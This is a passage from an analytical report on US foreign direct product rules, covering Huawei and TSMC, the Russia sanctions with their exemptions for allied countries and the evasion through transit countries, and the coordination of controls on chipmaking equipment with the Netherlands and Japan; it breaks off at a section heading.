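Under the rule, a supplier needed a licence only if it had "knowledge" that the item was destined for Huawei or a listed affiliate. Because a wafer spends months in production, BIS let factories ship chips until 14 September 2020 if production had started before 15 May. For Huawei's own designs and other items of the first kind, BIS exempted only shipments that were already on their way.

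### What BIS added in August

The May rule depended on who designed the chip. Huawei could no longer have its own processors made, but it could still buy finished processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer that also used TSMC's factories. A supplier could also argue that a chip bound for another company's assembly line was not "destined" for Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), in force from 17 August, removed the design condition. The rule now covered any chip a factory made with the required connection to Huawei, whoever had designed it.

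| | May 2020 | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose design | Huawei's or a listed affiliate's | Anyone's |
| Connection to Huawei | The supplier knows the item is destined for Huawei | The supplier knows the item will go into, or help make, something Huawei produces, buys or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the deal |
| Last shipping date for chips already in production | 14 September 2020 | 14 September 2020 |
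| Licence policy | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, but case by case for items that support only 4G or older networks |

BIS gave two reasons for dropping the condition that Huawei had designed the chip. First, companies had complained that they could not tell whose design a chip was, because several firms contribute to a modern chip at different stages. Dropping the condition solved that problem by making the rule broader. Second, an American company such as Qualcomm needed a licence to sell Huawei a phone processor and MediaTek did not, which BIS called an "uneven playing field". One commenter proposed granting licences to American sellers of non-sensitive parts, but BIS instead extended the restriction to their foreign rivals. This turned a rule meant to stop Huawei designing its own chips into a ban on selling it almost any chip.

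An industry association also asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as radio and signal chips made with processes from 2011 or earlier. BIS refused, saying it wanted to review every transaction. ArentFox Schiff concluded in *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* that the rule now covered a wide range of off-the-shelf commercial products.

The same notice added 38 affiliates in 21 places, many of them branches of Huawei's cloud business. It also ended all but the cybersecurity research provision of a temporary licence that had let suppliers keep existing Huawei networks and phones running.

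### The cut-off and its effects

Huawei had been TSMC's largest customer after Apple and brought in about 14% of its revenue in 2019, according to Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions* (2020). In TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held on 16 July, the company said it had accepted no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship it wafers after 14 September. AnandTech noted widespread speculation that Huawei had placed very large orders beforehand to stockpile chips.

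Huawei's stock of chips delayed the damage by some months. Its phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to 189 million in 2020 and about 35 million in 2021. The last figure exaggerates the rule's direct effect, because in November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of Chinese buyers. But the sale was itself a result of the rule, since Huawei sold Honor to let the brand keep buying chips. Company revenue rose slightly to 891 billion yuan in 2020, then fell by 29% to 637 billion in 2021, when revenue in the consumer division, which sells the phones, halved.

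Guo Ping, then one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in May 2020 that "survival" was the company's priority. Huawei survived, partly because the American government continued to license a good deal of trade with it. In November 2020 Qualcomm received permission to sell processors for 4G phones to Huawei. BIS approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth $61 billion, in the roughly five months to April 2021, according to documents that Congress released that October. That sum is the most that the suppliers could have sold, and actual sales were probably much lower. BIS revoked some of the licences in May 2024, including some held by Intel and Qualcomm.

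TSMC fared worse than Qualcomm. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said in June 2020 that it would apply for a licence, but Caixin Global (2020) reported that by July it had not decided whether to do so. In October it declined to comment on a report that it had received permission for limited supplies, according to Focus Taiwan (2020). Any permission it received did not restore supplies of the advanced processors. Taiwanese suppliers could have made a complaint about Qualcomm similar to the one Europeans made about American grain sales in 1982, but their government did not take up the matter.

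### Why TSMC complied without a Taiwanese law

TSMC did more than the text of the May rule required. China Economic Review's *TSMC falls into line with US export controls on Huawei* reports that when journalists asked Liu about apparent loopholes, he replied that the answer also depended on what the American government intended. His reply suggests that TSMC expected BIS to close any loophole it used, as BIS did in August.

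TSMC also had no practical way to avoid American jurisdiction. In July 2020 an analyst asked its managers whether they might build an advanced production line without American equipment, technology or intellectual property within five or ten years. The chief executive, C.C. Wei, said this would be extremely difficult and that the company was not trying to do it. TSMC introduces a new generation of technology about every two years and needs the best tools from every supplier to do it. A factory that spent a decade replacing American machines would end up several generations behind.

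Giving up Huawei as a customer also cost TSMC little. North American customers supplied about 60% of its revenue. On the July call, TSMC forecast growth of more than 20% for 2020 even without Huawei and raised its investment budget to at least $16 billion. Other phone and computer companies wanted the capacity, and revenue grew by 31% in dollar terms. The European turbine builders of 1982 did not have other buyers waiting like this. Counterpoint Research was more pessimistic about TSMC at the time, expecting it to lose both revenue and a partner in developing new processes.

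On 14 May, the day before the Huawei rule, TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona. Secretary of State Pompeo (2020) called the deal a "game changer" for the American chip industry in his official statement, *The United States Welcomes Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation's Intent to Invest*. France's Direction générale du Trésor, the economic department of its finance ministry, interpreted the plan as a response to American wishes and noted that the Huawei decision accompanied it. The timing suggests a connection between the factory and the rule, but does not establish that TSMC traded one for the other.

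Taiwan's government had its own reasons not to intervene. It relies on American weapons and diplomatic support against China, and it had kept Huawei equipment out of its mobile networks for years. It had no interest in Huawei's success comparable to France's interest in the Soviet gas and pipeline orders in 1982, and TSMC, its best-known company, was not asking for protection.

On the scale of foreign conduct set out earlier, this was toleration. Taiwan moved up a step only in June 2025, when it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) counts 601 additions in that update, drawn mainly from the lists of the United Nations and friendly countries. Taiwanese firms now need a permit to export controlled items to any listed buyer, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei,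 SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). This requirement is narrower than the American rule, which isn't limited to controlled items. It also came five years after the American rule and about eight months after the discovery that TSMC's chips had been reaching Huawei anyway.

### Seagate's reading of the rule

The August rule was broad enough to leave room for disagreement about what it covered. When it took effect, Seagate's two competitors in disk drives said publicly that they would stop selling to Huawei. Seagate, an American company, said that it could continue, and became Huawei's only supplier of disk drives.

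Seagate and BIS disagreed about which parts of the manufacturing process count. According to BIS's settlement order, Seagate had considered only the last stage of making a drive, whereas BIS held that it should have examined the whole process. When a commenter asked what "essential" equipment meant, BIS had answered in the August 2020 notice that listed equipment used at any stage of production qualified, including inspection and quality checks. Seagate's reading was hard to reconcile with that answer, but the company settled in April 2023 for the $300 million described earlier, so no court has ruled on who was right.

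Seagate shipped drives for about thirteen months, and the penalty came roughly nineteen months after the shipments ended. The fine equaled about 27% of the sales. For a company with fewer American assets, the risk of a delayed fine of that size might have been worth taking.

In June 2026 Bosch, the German engineering company, paid a proportionally larger penalty, equal to half the value of the controlled goods and software it had sold to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). Bosch had cooperated with investigators, and Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that it became the first company to avoid criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy. The case shows that Washington can collect from a company based in an allied country, but Bosch, like Seagate, has large American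 operations, so the case is weak evidence about companies that have none.

### The phone of August 2023

In late August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without announcing it beforehand. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC had made the phone's main processor in China using a 7-nanometre-class process. American officials had hoped Huawei would be unable to get such a chip.

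SMIC's factories contained a great deal of American equipment, so under the August 2020 rule a processor that SMIC made for Huawei needed an American licence just as much as one from TSMC. But the threat of American penalties was weaker against SMIC. BIS had already put the company on the Entity List in December 2020, and SMIC could expect Beijing's support if Washington went further. The direct product rule works on a manufacturer that has more to lose in the United States than it can gain from the forbidden customer, and by 2023 that was no longer true of SMIC. Washington could still try to restrict the machines and spare parts that SMIC had to import, but this depended heavily on the Netherlands and Japan.

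The phone was a smaller technical advance than much of the commentary suggested. Its chip was made with an older class of process than the 5-nanometre TSMC processor in Huawei's flagship phone of October 2020, three years earlier. In September 2023 Apple began selling a phone with a 3-nanometre processor. Huawei had returned to the market for expensive phones in China, where patriotic buyers and good cameras partly made up for the less advanced chip.

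### TSMC's dies in Huawei's AI chips

A more serious failure became public in October 2024. TechInsights opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors, which Chinese companies use for AI, and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. TSMC had supposedly made nothing for Huawei in four years.

Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer connected to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched Huawei's design, but it denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. A Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC had stopped shipping to the customer concerned (Fortune, 2024). Amid reports of an American inquiry, TSMC also promised to act promptly on any sign of a problem (Lim, 2024).

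TSMC should have noticed when a little-known company suddenly wanted hundreds of thousands of large AI processors. The Wire China pointed out that TSMC has only about 500 customers worldwide, and very few of them order such chips.

Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the research organisation RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two such dies, so the supply was enough for between 1 million and 1.5 million chips, before losses in packaging.

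The case exposed a weakness in the Huawei rule's knowledge requirement. A factory that honestly believes it is working for somebody else has no "knowledge" that the chip is for Huawei. TSMC may still have been liable under a separate rule. Since October 2022, BIS had required a licence to send chips above certain performance levels to any Chinese buyer, so liability would depend on what the chip could do, whoever ended up with it. But a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs) receives a chip's layout without a datasheet, and had been relying on its customers to tell it how powerful their chips were.

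In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation. Taiwan's economics minister, J.W. Kuo, replied that TSMC obeyed the law wherever it operated and that the ministry had heard nothing about a fine (Taipei Times, 2025). American law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a fine of $1 billion would imply at least $500 million in sales. BIS does not appear to have announced any penalty by early December 2026.

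### The due-diligence rule for foundries

BIS changed the rules for foundries in January 2025, before it had settled anything with TSMC. It put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the due-diligence rule, which requires foundries to presume that a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a controlled AI chip.

The rule as first issued sorted chip designers by how far BIS trusted them. BIS named the approved designers, which were mostly large, well-known companies. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries could count as authorised temporarily, and could keep that status later by applying to BIS. In both cases the foundry could accept the designer's own performance figures. For all other designers, including nearly all Chinese ones, the foundry needed a transistor count.

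The limit of 30 billion transistors was a rough way to tell an AI chip from a phone chip. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion, while a good phone processor of the time had around 20 billion. BIS planned to raise the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory, since ordinary chips gain transistors every year. The limits in the computer tiers of the 1990s also had to keep rising, but this time BIS wrote the increases into the rule in advance.

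The rule would probably have caught Sophgo's order, because Sophgo was not a trusted designer and the dies were large. A patient buyer could instead order through a company in a partner country or split a design into smaller dies for packaging in China. The packaging conditions address the second option, but they rely on the packaging companies to report honestly.

The arrangement also depends on TSMC's willingness to turn customers away, which it has shown so far. When BIS tightened the verification requirements in November 2026, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to some Chinese designers within days (Morales 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). The affected chips included ones for televisions and cars. A foundry facing a possible billion-dollar fine has good reason to refuse a harmless order rather than risk filling a forbidden one, so the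 rule may stop more trade than BIS intended.

### How much time the rule gained

The 2020 rule succeeded in restricting sales by companies outside the United States, which the pipeline sanctions had failed to do. No allied government ordered its companies to break the rule. Within four months it had ended one of the largest supply relationships in the industry, and Huawei's phone business outside China has never recovered.

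Conditions were unusually favorable for the rule to work. Only two companies in the world could make what Huawei needed. Huawei was the only named buyer and its affiliates were known, so suppliers could check orders against a list. Huawei also had no substitute supplier at first, because SMIC was several years behind TSMC. The rule became less effective as unlisted customers appeared alongside the affiliates and SMIC caught up enough to make a saleable phone chip.

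Critics argue that the rule brought about SMIC's progress. Before 2020, HiSilicon had good reason to use TSMC, whose factories were better, and Chinese toolmakers had trouble finding demanding customers. After the rule, Huawei had to put its money and engineers into Chinese production. In June 2026 its chairman, Xu Zhijun, publicly thanked the American government for making the growth of China's chip supply chain possible (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*). Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan by 2024, close to its peak.

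Xu has an obvious interest in making the bans look futile. Beijing was also spending heavily on chipmaking before 2019, including through a national investment fund set up in 2014, so some of the growth would have come anyway. But the part of the argument about Huawei's own behaviour is hard to dispute, because a company has little reason to finance a second-rate supplier while it can buy from the best one.

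In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. If Huawei met that plan, its output would grow several times over in a year but would still be a small fraction of American production.

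The two to three million dies that TSMC made by mistake complicate both sides of the argument. They outnumber everything Huawei planned to produce in 2026. Many of the Ascend chips that Chinese companies bought in 2024 and 2025 therefore reflected a leak in the American rule rather than Chinese factories replacing TSMC. Without the leak, Huawei would have had far fewer AI chips to sell in those years and a stronger reason to push SMIC to advance faster.

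On this evidence, the rule delayed Huawei by about three years in phone processors and by longer in AI chips, where Huawei still could not match the quantity or quality of what it might have bought from TSMC. Whether that delay was worth the faster growth of a Chinese supply chain depends on how much the United States values a lead in those years. The delay was longest where TSMC cooperated most fully, and TSMC did so for reasons that BIS did not create and cannot count on finding in every country.

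## Russia from 2022: a direct product rule with exemptions for partners

BIS extended the direct product rule to all of Russia on 24 February 2022, the day Russian troops invaded Ukraine. The new rules applied to a whole country's suppliers, rather than one company's as the Huawei rule had. The Huawei rule had applied to suppliers wherever they were, but the Russia rules exempted companies whose own governments adopted similar controls.

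### Two new rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) created one direct product rule for Russia as a whole and another for named Russian military buyers. The country-wide rule covered a foreign-made item if it met the usual test of American inputs and the seller knew it would go to Russia or into something made there. The rule excluded goods not on the American control list.

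The military rule had no such limit and covered almost everything except food and medicine. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, gave pencils and toothbrushes as examples of goods that these buyers could no longer receive, even though they were not on the control list. BIS marked the first 49 buyers with footnote 3 on the Entity List.

| | Huawei rule, August 2020 | Russia rule | Military rule |
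|---|---|---|---|
| American input | Sixteen classes of electronics, computing and telecoms technology and software | All listed technology and software in seven of the control list's ten categories | All listed technology and software |
| Foreign product | Any | Only items on the control list | Almost any |
| Buyers | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Anyone in Russia | 49 named buyers at first |
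| Licence policy | Mostly a presumption of denial | Denial, with exceptions such as flight safety and humanitarian needs | Denial in all cases |
| Exemption for partners | No | Yes | Yes |

The military rule was thus nearly a copy of the Huawei rule with different names on the list. The country-wide rule was a new kind of rule, because a supplier could no longer comply by checking its customers against a list. BIS expected it to produce about 2,000 extra licence applications a year, compared with only 350 from the new restrictions on goods already subject to American law.

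The Bureau of Industry and Security extended both rules to Belarus on 2 March 2022 because Belarus had helped the invasion. In April, its *Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations* widened the country-wide rule to all ten categories.

### How the exemption worked

Suppose that a German company designs an industrial controller with American software and wants to ship it to a Russian factory. Under a rule like the one for Huawei, the company would need permission from both BIS and German officials. The exemption removed the American requirement if BIS decided that Germany was committed to "substantially similar" controls. BIS published a list of exempt countries and could limit a country's exemption to certain goods. Once exempt, the company needed permission only from German officials, and German prosecutors handled any violation.

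BIS also relaxed the de minimis rule for partners. When a manufacturer in a listed country calculated the American share of its product, it could leave out American parts that were under only the lightest controls. This change did not apply to American-made goods, so a German distributor still needed a BIS licence to resell them to Russia.

The exemption for partner countries addressed the main European complaint about the 1982 pipeline sanctions, that American law conflicted with what the companies' own governments wanted. It covered companies in countries that had adopted matching controls, while those in countries that merely tolerated the American rule still had to apply to BIS for licenses. BIS later used the same kind of exemption in its rules on chipmaking equipment.

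The first list had 32 countries: the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Bureau of Industry and Security added South Korea in March 2022 through its *Addition to the List of Countries Excluded From Certain License Requirements* (2022). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland followed in April, bringing the total to 37.

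### Whether the exemption drew partners in

The timing suggests that the prospect of an exemption was mostly not why partners adopted their own controls. The first 32 governments were on the list when the rule took effect, so they had made their commitments before any of their companies had to apply for an American licence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's analysis, *US Imposes Broad New Economic Sanctions and Export Controls*, concludes that coordination with allies led to a more tailored American rule. European governments also had a war on their border and had been sanctioning Russia since 2014. Taiwan and Singapore imposed controls of their own without being among the 37 exempted partners.

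South Korea is the best candidate for a government that changed its policy to get the exemption. BIS left it off the first list of exempt countries, which exposed its electronics companies to American licensing, and it earned a place within two weeks. But BIS exempted countries that had promised controls as well as those already applying them. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that South Korea and Taiwan kept selling meaningful amounts of war-critical goods to Russia until early 2023.

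The exemption probably affected what the partners banned more than whether they acted, since it gave them a reason to copy the American list. They still copied it loosely. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Trade Sanctions against Russia* that the banned products differed substantially between countries. In the high-tech categories where the bans were concentrated, governments left at least as much trade legal as they prohibited. A government with no dispute of its own with the target would presumably need a stronger incentive to impose controls than an exemption from American licensing requirements.

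### How far Russia's imports fell

The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks 50 types of goods that Western governments consider most useful to Russian weapons makers, from chips to machine tools. In its July 2026 figures, Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period and had not returned to its pre-war level. Direct sales from countries with export controls, once more than half of the total, had almost disappeared. China's share had risen from 25–30% to about 75%.

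These numbers probably overstate the fall. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, so the institute adds up the sales to Russia that other countries report, and sellers who fear sanctions have reason to hide their sales. The institute also openly advocates tighter controls.

In *Trade Sanctions* (2025), Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues used better data, Russia's own customs records, but for a shorter period, up to December 2023. They compared the change in sanctioned imports with the change in unsanctioned ones, which helps to separate the effect of the bans from the war's general disruption. They studied thousands of products, many with no military use.

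- Imports of a banned product from a country that had banned it fell by 55% relative to other imports.
- Imports of banned products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%.
- Total imports of banned products fell by 27%, so the new routes made up for about half of the loss.
- Companies that had relied on banned goods before the war lost 14% of their revenue relative to other Russian companies, and those in science and technology lost about 20%.

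Chips were harder to replace than most goods. An earlier edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia bought about $20 million of the most sensitive chips a month from the Netherlands in 2021. In December of that year it bought $63 million, apparently to build a stockpile. Hong Kong then became the main source, but it supplied less than the Netherlands alone had. By 2025, Chinese sellers accounted for 95% of reported exports to Russia of static converters, which change electric current from one form to another. They did not take over the processor trade in the same way, and much of what Hong Kong sent may have been Western products.

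### What Russia paid

In 2025 Russia paid Chinese sellers a premium of about 300% on war-critical goods, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. A part that cost China's other customers $100 would have cost a Russian buyer about $400. The premium was also close to 300% for computer-controlled machine tools, which Russia can hardly buy elsewhere. Machine tools were the only group of goods that Russia imported more of than before the controls.

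Russia's premium over world prices across all its suppliers, however, was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. The two figures differ because the higher one compares Russia only with China's other customers, who may be buying cheaper versions of the same type of product. Russia was also already paying China a premium in 2021, before the controls. The higher figure is therefore good evidence that Russia depends on China, but weaker evidence of what the controls cost it.

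### Where the parts in Russian weapons come from

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, a summary of an earlier KSE Institute report, states that almost all foreign components found on the battlefield came from companies based in the countries with controls. Most were made elsewhere and reached Russia through distributors in places like China, Hong Kong and Turkey. Yet companies based in the countries with controls produced only about half of the battlefield goods that Russia imported between January and October 2023. The shares may differ partly because imports include goods such as Chinese machine tools, which can help to make a missile but don't end up in its wreckage. Russia may also have had some of the recovered chips in warehouses before the war.

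Customs records also point to resale. Egorov and colleagues found that goods made in countries that had imposed sanctions accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in Russia's imports of banned products from friendlier countries. Up to the end of 2023, Russia mostly got its old suppliers' products through new routes and switched much less to products made in friendly countries.

### Producing countries and transit countries

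The 2022 coalition was mainly an agreement among producing countries. A producing country can stop a sale at the factory or at its own border, and any advanced product has few producers. Transit trade is harder to control, because chips can be resold from many places and a trader who loses one route can try another. The KSE Institute's figures show roughly how quickly such trade can grow or shrink.

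| Place | Role in Russia's imports of war-critical goods |
|---|---|
| China | About 75% of the reported total |
| Hong Kong | Main source of the most sensitive chips |
| United Arab Emirates | About 5% in 2023; publishes no detailed trade data |
| Turkey | Imports too much for its own use to isolate resale to Russia |
| India | Electronic parts and similar goods: $1–10 million a month in 2023, $137 million in August 2024, $7 million in September 2024 |
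| Malaysia | Mechanical and optical parts: $20 million in August 2024, under $1 million a month for most of 2025 |

Central Asia and the Caucasus did less overall to offset the sanctions than their sudden boom in imports suggested. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) estimates that trade linked to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact, though more than half for many individual products. Some of this trade needed no local reseller, because exporters declared goods for Kazakhstan and sent them by road or rail across Russia, and the goods never arrived. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this method accounted for about half of the abnormal exports from the European Union and Britain to the three countries.

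Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* identifies Germany and Italy as the main drivers of the export surge to the region. Both countries were on the exemption list, so it was largely up to their own customs officers to question the sudden rise in machine exports to Kyrgyzstan. By exempting partners, BIS had accepted that the control's effectiveness would depend on their enforcement. Some partners worked together on enforcement, and September guidance from five governments, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Patterns, Products of Concern Identified for Russia Export Controls Evasion*, gave exporters a shared list of 45 product codes to check and three suspicious patterns to look for among importers outside the coalition.

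### What moved some transit countries

On paper, the American rule also covered a trader in Bishkek who resold a German machine to Russia. But such a trader may have no American suppliers, so the threat of losing them, which worked on TSMC, has little force. In August 2024 BIS extended the military rule to listed procurement companies in third countries, according to BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2024). A listed trading company can, however, close and reopen under a new name more easily than a chip factory can.

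Banks are easier to threaten, because most need access to dollars. In December 2023 President Joe Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled transactions for Russia's military industry. These *secondary* sanctions penalise outsiders who deal with the target. According to Risinger and colleagues, the deputy head of the US Treasury reportedly sent a warning letter to India's banking association in July 2024. Indian sales of electronic parts and similar goods to Russia still peaked in August, but fell by about 95% in September. American officials gave similar warnings in Central Asia, where behaviour also changed.

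The effect on China was smaller. The Japan Times (2024) reported Commerce Department figures showing that shipments of priority goods to Russia fell 28% through Hong Kong and 19% through mainland China between January and May 2024. China still sold Russia $1.9 billion of such goods in the first half of 2025, according to SCEEUS's *Despite Falling Oil and Car Shipments Dragging Down Headline Trade Figures*. Hong Kong's government says it enforces only United Nations sanctions. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) counted 55 companies there that sent Russia at least $55 million of critical goods between 2024 and February 2025. Taiwanese products made up 54% of the dual-use goods.

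In April 2026 the European Union put pressure on Kyrgyzstan by banning sales of certain metalworking machines and communications equipment to the country. It was the EU's first use of a power it had created against sanctions evasion (Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time, bans exports of some machines* (2026) lists the product codes). Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, reports that the EU cited a twelvefold rise in Kyrgyz exports of priority and similar goods to Russia and an eightfold rise in Kyrgyz imports of them from the EU. In July the EU also listed three Kyrgyz companies and a Kyrgyz bank (Ismailov, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*, 2026).

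Kyrgyzstan's government had begun closing companies by May. The Times of Central Asia's *Sanctions Compliance* reports that by 20 October 2026, 52 had stopped operating, another 57 were in compulsory liquidation and state banks had shut more than 240 accounts. Kyrgyzstan has not joined the sanctions, but its officials are acting against companies that could get its banks and wider economy into trouble. This is more than toleration but less than a matching law. The number of closed companies doesn't show how much trade has stopped.

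Nobody has applied comparable pressure to China. Deryugina and Shepotylo argue in *China's Support for Russia* (2026) that Europe could, because it bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025. They propose offering Beijing staged access to European markets if it verifiably ends military-relevant support for Russia, with penalties if it does not. They accept that China might retaliate and recommend that Europe first stockpile critical minerals. The risk of retaliation helps to explain why Western governments have moved more readily against Kyrgyz traders and Indian banks than against China, which supplies three-quarters of the goods.

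## Chipmaking equipment: the Netherlands, Japan and the MATCH Act

The coalition against Russia worked best where its members made the goods themselves, and American, Dutch and Japanese companies make nearly all advanced chipmaking machines. These machines are also harder to resell than chips, because a lithography machine is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to install it. If the three governments agreed on what China may buy, traders in other countries would have little to sell it.

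The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have been negotiating since 2022 and still disagree about which machines to control and whether to keep repairing those already in China. In April 2026 members of Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to copy American controls and apply American law to the companies of any ally that missed it. As of 5 December 2026, the bill had not become law.

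### What the United States restricted in October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS put new types of chipmaking equipment on its control list for China. It also restricted sales to advanced chip factories there, whatever the product. A supplier needed a licence to send any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary valve, to a factory in China that made

- logic chips with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one,
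- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less, or
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

A further provision barred "US persons" from helping such a factory without a licence, even if everything they supplied was foreign. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, as well as anyone inside the United States. An American engineer employed by a Dutch company could therefore break American law by repairing a Dutch machine in Wuhan. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory.

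BIS relaxed this provision a year later by exempting people who work for companies based in the United States or in close partner countries, so ASML's American engineers could go back to work.

BIS's 2022 rules included a direct product rule for AI chips but not for chipmaking equipment. A Dutch or Japanese machine with little American content was therefore outside the EAR, and its maker could still sell it to a factory that American companies had to refuse. American officials hoped the Dutch and Japanese governments would close this gap with their own laws.

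### Why the controls depended on two foreign companies

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes them. The Dutch government blocked the first sale of one to China in 2019 under heavy American pressure, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a summary by the Dutch news site IO+ of reporting in the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*.

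Chinese factories instead use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or longer. The most capable, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon make them. A factory can print lines finer than the machine's normal limit by splitting a pattern into several exposures, but each exposure must line up with the one before. This method costs more and wastes more chips. SMIC used it to make the processor in Huawei's 2023 phone, and Huawei's Ascend AI chips also depend on it.

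Tokyo Electron is almost as hard to avoid. It sells roughly nine in ten of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material and develop them after exposure. It also competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition equipment.

### The understanding of January 2023

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment in Washington on 27 January 2023. They published no text, and each government then wrote its own rules. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the Dutch rules to parliament on 8 March in a letter that named neither China nor ASML. Japan's trade ministry said that its controls did not target any particular country.

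| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Machines | Listed equipment, plus any American item for an advanced Chinese factory | 23 types, from cleaning to lithography | The best immersion machines and some deposition equipment |
| Ban on supplying advanced factories in general | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on what its nationals may do abroad | Yes | No comparable rule | No comparable rule |

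The Netherlands and Japan controlled listed products, while the United States also restricted sales to particular factories. Tokyo Electron could sell an etching machine to SMIC's most advanced factory if the machine was not on the Japanese list, even though an American company could not sell a similar one there. The same was true of parts. The gap was larger for maintenance. European law restricts technical help mainly when it supports weapons, so the Dutch government had no ready equivalent of the American limits on what individuals may do. ASML needed Dutch licences for some parts and software for listed machines, but it could keep most of its machines in China running.

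Japan's rule took effect more than nine months after the American one, and the Dutch rule almost eleven months after it, which gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. ASML could also keep delivering listed machines under existing licences until the end of 2023. The Dutch government withdrew part of one of those licences shortly before it expired, after American officials reportedly asked for deliveries to stop.

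### Two older machines

The Dutch list covered immersion machines with a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better. Dedicated chuck overlay is how closely one exposure lines up with another on the same machine. ASML's older 1970i and 1980i models were slightly less accurate, so they needed no Dutch licence, but a skilled chipmaker could still use them to make advanced chips.

In October 2023 BIS used the zero de minimis threshold described earlier to extend American law to machines with an accuracy of up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to advanced factories. This covered both models. ASML now needed American permission for some sales of a Dutch-made machine that Dutch law did not restrict.

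In September 2024, about ten months after the American rule took effect, the Dutch government put both models under its own controls, which ended the American requirement. ASML called the change technical and kept its sales forecast, since it already needed a licence for the most sensitive customers and would now apply to the Dutch government. In April 2025 the Dutch government also added some measuring and inspection equipment to its list.

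### The December 2024 rules

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they might use the direct product rule against companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. When BIS issued new rules on 2 December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, where the two companies are based.

One new rule applied to listed chipmaking equipment going to Macau or any country in Group D:5. Another applied to a wider range of equipment going to Chinese chip factories marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List. BIS added 140 organisations to the list that day, many of them Chinese toolmakers.

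These rules introduced a new input test, which brought a foreign machine under American law if it contained even one chip made with American technology or equipment. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. For example, an etching machine that a South Korean company designs and builds from otherwise Korean parts is subject to the EAR if TSMC made its controller chip, because TSMC's factory uses American inspection machines.

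The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covered all the high-bandwidth memory then in production. The worldwide direct product rule for advanced computing brought Korean-made memory under American law. BIS made no exception for allied countries, but it exempted memory already built into a processor's package. Analysts estimated that China bought between a fifth and a third of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory.

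### Who was exempt

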